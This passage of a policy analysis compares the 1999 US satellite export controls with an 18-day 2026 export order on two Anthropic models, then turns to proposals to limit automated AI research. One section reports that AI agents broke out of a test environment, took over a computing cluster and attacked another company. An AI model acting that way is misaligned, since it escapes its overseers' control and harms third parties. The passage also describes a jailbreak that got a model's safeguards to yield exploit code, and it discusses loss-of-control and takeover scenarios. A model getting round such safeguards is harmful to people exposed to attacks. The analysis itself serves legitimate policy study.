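The telecommunications crash is another complication. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002. Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large constellation, and half a million American telecommunications workers lost their jobs in two years. Hoffner considers the crash a key reason for the fall in the US share.

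A slump that hit every manufacturer equally would leave their market shares unchanged. This one may have hurt American manufacturers more, because many American operators buy only American satellites. But the companies he names were building networks in low orbit, and the US share of geostationary launches fell as well. The crash therefore explains the 19-point fall in the US share of all communications satellites better than it explains the ten-point fall in the share of geostationary ones.

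Finally, Hoffner thinks that Europe and China would have built up their space industries anyway, for reasons of security, employment and technology. China launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000, and Europe did the same in 2005. Europe's two leading commercial satellite designs, Astrium's Eurostar 3000 and Alcatel's Spacebus 4000, also support his view, because they were already on offer in 1998, before Congress changed the rules.

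The influence of the export rules is clearer with components. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the European Space Agency reportedly spent a year studying the effects of the American rules, and a European star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, was then redesigned without American parts. American companies also said that the agency had paid for competing products and told European firms to find suppliers outside the United States. European governments may have wanted their own suppliers in any case, but the American rules gave them a reason to pay for the development of parts they could otherwise have bought from American companies.

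### What the buyers did

Van Atta and colleagues tested whether the data supported the industry's complaints. They interviewed American manufacturers and many of their suppliers, and built a database of satellites launched from 1995 to 2006. They found "little quantitative evidence" that export controls had made the main American manufacturers less successful abroad.

The most informative check was to follow individual customers. If the rules were driving buyers away, operators that used to buy American satellites should have stopped after 1999. The only major customer that clearly did was Telesat, a Canadian operator, which had bought 15 satellites from American companies before 1999 and then bought three in a row from Astrium. It told an American manufacturer that export controls were the reason.

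Other customers did not follow. Intelsat, the largest buyer of commercial geostationary satellites, placed one order with Astrium in 2000, possibly because of the rules, but then went back to American firms. Eutelsat, a European operator, had always bought European satellites. In 2005, their best year, European manufacturers launched seven satellites for customers outside Europe. Two were ordered in 1999 from a firm the customer already used, two were for an American operator that had bought from Alcatel before and now had a European owner, one was for Thailand, which had never bought American, and one was the third European satellite for China. Only Telesat, which bought the seventh, looked like a customer that American firms had lost because of the rules.

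The researchers also compared satellites that American firms built for export with those they built for domestic customers. The exported satellites generally took less time to deliver, whereas they should have taken longer if licensing had slowed production. Delivery times for exports became more variable in 2000, the first full year under the new rules, then steadied over the next few years, perhaps because manufacturers learned to manage the licences. Exports also held up as a share of the manufacturers' revenue from commercial geostationary satellites. They averaged about half over the whole period, fell below that in 2004 and 2005, and recovered to 60% in 2006.

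Domestic sales are the closest thing to a comparison group in this evidence, but export controls affected them too. Mowry pointed out that even an American satellite launched on an American rocket for an American customer needed a State Department licence, because European companies provided more than 70% of the insurance. Delivery times also leave out customers who never ordered from American firms. If the buyers most worried about delay had all gone to Astrium, American firms could still have delivered their remaining exports on time.

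Component suppliers showed no obvious decline either. American companies had 28% of the known subcontracts on European commercial satellites launched from 1998 to 2001, and 27% on those launched from 2002 to 2005. The data were incomplete, however, and did not include the value of each subcontract.

Boeing's own troubles, rather than the export rules, could account for a good part of the business that went to Europe. Its share of the geostationary market fell 11 points, from 31% in 1995–99 to 20% in 2000–06, which is slightly more than the whole American decline. Under the same export rules, Lockheed Martin lost five points and Space Systems/Loral gained three. Boeing's satellites also had the most faults per satellite between 1996 and 2002, and operators rated the company worst for ease of use and customer support. Lockheed Martin sponsored the studies behind these ratings, so they deserve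 some caution, but the faults worried insurers as well as customers.

Van Atta and colleagues did not think they had disproved the industry's case. Companies had described specific contracts they lost because of licensing, and the worst delays were too recent to appear in the launch data. State Department licensing got faster between 1999 and 2002 but then slowed, and by 2006 the median application that needed review by other departments took 70 days. Most satellites launched by 2006 had been ordered before the delays got that bad. The researchers warned that by the time the damage showed up in hard data, it might be impossible to reverse. The US share in 2013 suggests that the big manufacturers, at least, did not suffer such lasting damage.

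### A plausible range

The controls certainly cost some business. Telesat said it left because of them, and its three satellites were worth about $200 million each, or $600 million in total. That averages almost $90 million a year from one customer over the seven years from 2000 to 2006.

Market share gives a rough idea of how much higher the total could be. Nineteen commercial geostationary satellites were launched worldwide in 2005, a market of $3.8 billion at $200 million each. If the export rules caused only the four-point fall in US share after 2001, they cost American manufacturers about $150 million a year, and if they caused the whole ten-point fall, they cost $380 million. These figures leave out components and services. They are also too low if the US share would otherwise have risen, but that seems unlikely because European competitors were improving so quickly.

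The surveys suggest somewhat more, $250 million to $590 million a year, but they cover the whole space industry and probably count some contracts twice. Overall, the evidence supports a loss of $100 million to $600 million a year while the rules were in force, most likely around $300 million. A loss of $300 million would be about 7% of American satellite manufacturers' average annual revenue of $4.2 billion in 2002–06, which is enough to hurt a company but much less than the industry's figure of $21 billion implies.

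Van Atta and colleagues found little evidence that the control had harmed the manufacturers, but they still recommended narrowing it because buyers could get equivalent satellites from Europe.

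## The 18-day export control on two AI models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States had controlled AI chips for years. In January 2025 it had issued a rule on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The United States had never controlled access to a model running on its maker's own computers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

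People still dispute the cost of the satellite controls, which lasted more than 15 years. The government withdrew the AI order after 18 days, and by the next morning critics were writing that the damage would be hard to repair.

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems screened its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

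Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

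Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two rival theories circulating at the time: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A normal export control stops a firm's foreign sales, but this one also stopped domestic sales of the two models. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers whose software automatically called Fable 5 had to find and reroute those connections, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access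 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised.

### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

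Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported capabilities gave that concern a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using this power to restrict Canadians and Germans too. The other power, in section 4817 of Title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. In a letter on 18 June, members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

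It was also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

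Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. But people can also recover source code from a compiled program with a lot of work, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled code.

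An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

### Anthropic's foreign staff

The deemed-export rule gave the government a better case for covering Anthropic's own foreign employees. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the whole model, and the Harvard essay accepts that such access is probably a release.

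Normally the rule would still exempt many of these employees, because whether a licence is needed depends on the employee's home country. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination, so it covered employees of every foreign nationality.

The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, who include many of the foreign-born engineers at American AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, therefore overstate the effect when they say that a ban of this kind locks most engineers at these companies out of their own best models. They base this on the foreign-born share of technical staff, which is up to 70% at the leading companies. But according to Froman, the people affected included some who had created and maintained the models.

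### Easing and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

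By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and to report serious jailbreaks to them quickly.

Anthropic also made what amounts to a foreign availability argument. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, a Chinese product already matched the behavior that had prompted the order.

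However, the order covered both models in full, and by Anthropic's own account nothing else matched Mythos 5 at hacking. A finding of foreign availability would therefore have depended on whether officials compared the full models or only the behavior described in the Amazon report. The formal test would have been too slow anyway, since it gives officials four months to reach a finding.

### GLM-5.2 and Fugu Ultra

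On 13 June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means its weights are published and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Z.ai promoted it as usable regardless of borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Within about two weeks the Japanese AI company Sakana was advertising its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to American policy.

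At most, the order affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it described the model. It cannot have caused Z.ai to build it. The letter reached Anthropic when it was already 5:21 on Saturday morning in Beijing. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and a model of that size takes more than a day to train.

Sakana's slogan resembles the one European manufacturers used for ITAR-free satellites. The satellites took about three years to reach the market, but an AI company with a model nearly ready only had to change its advertising.

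GLM-5.2's daily use grew about 27-fold and its number of customers about 80-fold in the first full week after launch, according to an executive at Vercel, a company that gives developers access to AI models (Quartz, 2026). Large multiples are to be expected because new models start with almost no users. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the price. Opus 4.8 was on sale throughout the order, so many of these customers had a comparable American model available and probably chose the Chinese one because it was cheaper.

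### Allied governments

The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, but the order cut off that access days later. The loss of access weakened allies' cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). G7 governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

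Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve rather than try to match the leading American and Chinese companies, which they think only a handful of countries could afford to do.

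The allies thus mostly wanted more dependable access to American models. On 18 June, while both models were unavailable, South Korea's science ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*.

### Customers' use of Chinese models

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI models, provides the most detailed figures on which models customers use. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to rivals backfires, and cite OpenRouter data showing that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of tokens in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

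But AIGazine had reported the same 61% by mid-April, two months before the order. By 2 June, Tunguz put open-weight models from all countries at 69%. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (GodelNumbering, 2026) counted only the ten largest developers and found that open models' share rose from 40% in March to 60% in mid-June.

| Date | What the share measures | Share | Source |
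|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Chinese models, all tokens | 4.5% | Quartz |
| March 2026 | Open models, ten largest developers | 40% | GodelNumbering |
| By mid-April 2026 | Chinese models, all tokens | 61% | AIGazine |
| By 2 June 2026 | Open-weight models, all countries | 69% | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | Open models, ten largest developers | 60% | GodelNumbering |
| February to early July 2026 | Chinese models, US companies' tokens | over 30% every week, peak 46% | Quartz |
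| Late July 2026 | Chinese models, US companies' tokens | about 60% | eWeek |

These sources count different things, so the levels are not comparable. They agree, however, that the shift was well under way before 12 June.

The last two rows are the best evidence that the order might have mattered. Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens had peaked at 46% by early July, and later that month eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reported a much higher figure. If both sources counted the same way, the share jumped soon after the order. But the recent release of GLM-5.2, or Moonshot's release of a large new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, could explain the jump without the order.

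Token counts also exaggerate how much business American companies lost. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than the top American ones. If the Chinese models handled 60% of the tokens at a fifth of the price, they would earn only about 23% of the revenue. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models.

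Many businesses buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter does not count those purchases. The payments company Ramp tracks its business customers' spending on AI. Among customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026), though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

In June the AI startup Lindy moved all its work from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its chief executive said costs fell steeply as a result. Legion LegalTech, which had a real grievance about the order, went to court to get Fable 5 back.

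### The dispute over blocking releases

James Lewis of CEPA argues that the United States overrates how unique its technology is, and that misapplied controls encourage foreign competitors. He writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but gives no figures. He also claims that at least four other countries match or nearly match America's hacking abilities. The models were less evenly matched in a British and American government test in July. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

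Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model like Mythos could do serious harm if its safeguards failed. They want the United States to sell its models to the world but regulate them at home, and they point out that China already requires a security assessment before any public release. More than 700 Chinese models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those standards. It also warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

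A law of that kind could also take a model away from foreign customers, but they would know the test in advance and lose access on the same terms as Americans. Much of the criticism in June was about how suddenly the order came and its focus on nationality, so it is weaker evidence against a published safety test that applies to everyone. The government could also restrict a release without an export control. On 26 June, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request.

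### Signs of lasting loss

AI customers can switch suppliers, as Lindy did, much faster than satellite buyers could, so a company can lose business even during a short ban. Customers can switch back just as easily once the ban ends. A lasting loss is more likely where a customer has invested in an alternative, for example by adapting an open-weight model to its own data or building a national system on one. Few could have done this in 18 days, though some may have decided to.

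Foreign customers have the most reason to fear another order, so if the June order did lasting damage, American models should have lost more market share abroad than at home after 12 June. The OpenRouter figures cannot show whether they did, because some cover only American companies and the rest combine all customers.

Forecasts of Anthropic's value suggest that much of the expected harm was temporary. FutureSearch, which had modelled the effect of the ban, reran its forecast after the withdrawal. Its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It judged that half to three-quarters of the downside added by the ban had gone.

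Anthropic still listed the order as a risk in its prospectus when it prepared to go public that autumn. It warned that the government might take similar action again, which could seriously harm its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies must disclose such risks whether or not they have lost business, so the warning does not show that customers had left.

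## Proposals to limit AI research automation and the objection from foreign competition

The June 2026 order controlled who could use two finished models. It left Anthropic free to build its next models however it liked, even if AI did most of the work. By the end of the year, members of Congress, employees of AI companies and some of those companies' leaders wanted limits on the research itself. Their opponents, and many of their allies, worried that China would take the lead if the limits applied only to American companies.

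### Automation at Anthropic

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's performance data, staffing and computing power and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

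The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own tests as of August. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

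According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Competition thus already limits what the public can learn about automation, and a government would need this kind of evidence to regulate it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

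The limits are meant to prevent several harms. If AI abilities improve much faster, governments and companies will have less time to prepare defenses against new cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Developers may lose control of their systems, as OpenAI did in July when its agents broke out of a test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. IFP adds that a company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's could gain a dangerous amount of power. It considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate. Amodei (2026) is more alarmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

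### Limits on American companies alone

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest proposal on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

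Both the ban and the pause would take effect whether or not other countries acted. The bill makes it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but American companies would have to stop even if the talks failed. By contrast, the old Export Administration Act let the President keep a control despite foreign supply, but the control lapsed if talks with the suppliers failed.

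The bill would affect research automation mainly through the pause. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That ban would target the research process directly and presumably let companies improve their models with people in charge. Support for the broader bill was uncertain from the start, partly because the sponsors had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

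An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own. The export restriction would give other governments a reason to match the American limit, but it would add little pressure on China, which already faces controls on the best American chips.

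In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a milder law. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei's September essay had put coordination among democracies before coordination with China, but said the steps need not come strictly in that order. Congress could therefore pass such a law without waiting for China.

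Anthropic took some steps without a law requiring them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company committed to the embedded evaluators in September and had begun working with them by November, when it also disclosed a training delay.

The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September it signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the White House that day, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project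 optimism and police yourselves."

### Limits that depend on other countries

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers asked for the means to slow down later, together with others, but did not ask any company to slow down now. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific evidence for its claims and is vague enough to cover many different policies.

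In IFP's own conditional version, officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. Only after a company crossed a threshold would the government encourage it to move researchers and chips from that work to either putting existing models to wider use or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. IFP does not think the evidence justifies putting the plan into effect yet, and most of its 23 recommendations are preparations.

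It judges those preparations by five criteria, including that they should not systematically disadvantage "more cautious labs and countries". A threshold that bound only American companies would probably fail this criterion, which reflects a worry close to the one behind the foreign availability rule. IFP says the US government could perhaps enforce a domestic limit today just by threatening legal action, but that this might disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

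IFP's first answer to this problem is technology that would let rivals check on each other. Meters in a data centre could record how much power its chips draw and so indicate what kind of work they are doing, without revealing the work itself. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of a rival's computations to see whether they match what it reported. A trusted AI system could read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its own memory. None of this is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without such tools, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and IFP warns that "pacing" might then require a pause.

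The second answer to the objection is to extend the American lead. IFP puts that lead over China at about eight months and thinks that tighter export controls, along with measures against distillation and the theft of model weights, could in the best case extend it to more than two years. American companies could then spend some of that time on safety without falling behind. But the export controls may be unilateral too. The MATCH Act, which IFP supports, requires the administration to negotiate with allies over controls on chipmaking equipment or else impose them alone. How long the lead lasted would depend on how quickly foreign firms replaced the equipment.

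Several writers want a treaty instead. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to cap the electrical power of new data centres, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding capacity. Such a cap would be fairly easy to check, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. It would do less about existing data centres. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, cites an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early language model, now costs about $73, down from around $43,000. With similar efficiency gains, companies could keep improving AI on the chips they have.

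ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, with monitoring of the chips and data centres that could be used to build it. The agreement would take effect only after a critical mass of countries had joined, so no country would have to go first. Countries that stayed out might face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that treaty members might have to use military force against a country that refused to stop, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

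### US-China talks

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI but had not agreed to any limits. In September, the month of Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded the reporting channel. IFP suggested using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on automated research and to begin discussing how each side could check on the other. The safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 are a small precedent.

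Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

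The term "human control" could in principle cover AI systems that design their successors, but the only specific commitment either side described was about weapons. An American limit on research automation would therefore still have been unilateral at the end of the year.

### Whether to act alone

Anthropic argued in June that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It also argued that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) notes that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China and considers China unlikely to join a slowdown.

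Other industry leaders have taken similar positions. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

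This view suits companies that profit from continuing, but it is also reasonable, because a company that stopped alone would give up its lead and leave most of the danger in place. Anthropic said in its report only that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less, as a summary from Fudan University notes, so a lone pause could still have some benefit. Anthropic has so far acted alone when the burden was bearable, by admitting evaluators and delaying training, and has asked others to act with it when the burden was too great.

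Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI think each country should ban superintelligence whatever the others do, because a system that nobody can control threatens first the country that builds it. They oppose a unilateral ban on data centres, which they call "unilateral disarmament", because chips and current AI models are also useful in war, science and business. It is not clear whether they would support a unilateral ban on automating AI research. Full recursive self-improvement is close to what they would ban outright, but a research agent that writes code and runs experiments is useful in the same way as the chips and models they want to keep.

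The argument on the If Anyone Builds It site depends on how political leaders see the odds. Some would gamble on superintelligence if they believed it had a 95% chance of making its owner rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If leaders believed it was certain to kill everyone, they would have no reason to race, and foreign competition would stop being an objection. But they would first have to be persuaded, and in 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government acted as if it thought catastrophe was certain.

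*America First* asks whether a treaty is needed at all. If Chinese developers make progress largely by copying American models, slowing American developers might slow everyone. Under the foreign availability test, the Chinese model would be like a foreign machine full of American parts, and would not count as an independent supply. The argument works only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models, and a company that has learned from those models can also go on to do its own research.

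Other critics think the fear of falling behind is itself the mistake. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries that drop safeguards to win a race become less secure and gain a lead of months at best. A Lawfare essay also criticizes the idea of a race that America must win at all costs, and shows how widely people in Washington use it. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without "European style regulations", and a trade group used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

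Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. These are fair questions, but they leave open what would happen if automation made the lead large.

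The objection from foreign competition is weak against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific measures safety advocates seek would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. It adds that most supporters of a complete pause want it to be mutual.

A ban on automating research could erode the American lead far more. Suppose American companies are ahead by eight months of progress at the pre-automation pace, and a ban returns them to that pace. A rival that automates and moves twice as fast gains one month of progress every month and catches up in eight months. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the pre-automation pace, it would need 20 months. A rival that cannot automate and moves at the same pace as the American companies would never catch up. The calculation is crude, but it shows why opponents have a stronger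 case against limiting automation than against requiring audits or incident reports. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's milder plan.

### Company safeguards that depend on rivals

AI companies have written a version of the same objection into their own safety policies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not operate a system safely, and says none has followed through. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy both qualify such promises with an exception for what competitors do.

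| | Foreign availability rule (Part 768) | OpenAI's clause, 2025 | Anthropic's clause, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A comparable item is available from a non-US source in sufficient quantity | Another developer builds or releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
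| Who decides | Commerce Department | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What follows | The licence requirement ends, unless the President overrides the finding | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| What else is required | Talks with the supplier countries if the President keeps the control | A public admission, and no meaningful increase in overall risk | An admission of the overall risk, and an effort to get the US government to regulate |

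The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the safeguards it would adopt on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry.

The clauses and the export rule both assume that a restriction no longer serves its purpose once someone else supplies the same thing without it. The clauses are easier to satisfy because the companies decide for themselves whether this has happened, while an exporter has to convince officials. The companies also don't have to establish how much the other supplier can provide, which may be reasonable for AI, since a single unguarded model can serve very many users.

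An American competitor can trigger the clauses as easily as a Chinese one, whereas only foreign supply counts under the export rule. Much of the pressure on an American AI company comes from other American companies. A national law that bound all of them would remove that pressure even if China did nothing, which makes Amodei's call for legislation easier to understand.

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, a requirement the export rule lacks. The promise does restrain OpenAI, but only relative to its rival's standards. If the most careless developer lowers its standards, OpenAI can lower its own, as long as it stays slightly more protective and judges that the overall risk has not grown meaningfully.

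## How a limit on research at home differs from a ban on sales abroad

A limit on automating AI research would restrict what a company does in its own laboratory, not what it sells, as the 1999 satellite rules did. The company could keep selling its existing models to anyone without permission, so its losses would come later than the satellite makers' did, and partly in different ways.

### The satellite mechanism applied to AI research

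A research limit would cost nothing in foreign sales on the day it took effect, because the product would be the same as the day before. The losses would start with the next model. Suppose a company could release a better model in March if it let AI do most of the research, but not until September if people were in charge. It would lose customers only if a rival released something better in those six months. In the replacement model, Q (the value of the lost sales) would start at zero and grow with each late release.

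An export control normally leaves the home market alone. American satellite makers, for example, could still sell to the Pentagon and to American operators under export controls. A limit on research would delay a company's models at home as well as abroad. American businesses already use Chinese models heavily, so the company would also lose sales at home, unless Congress kept foreign models out.

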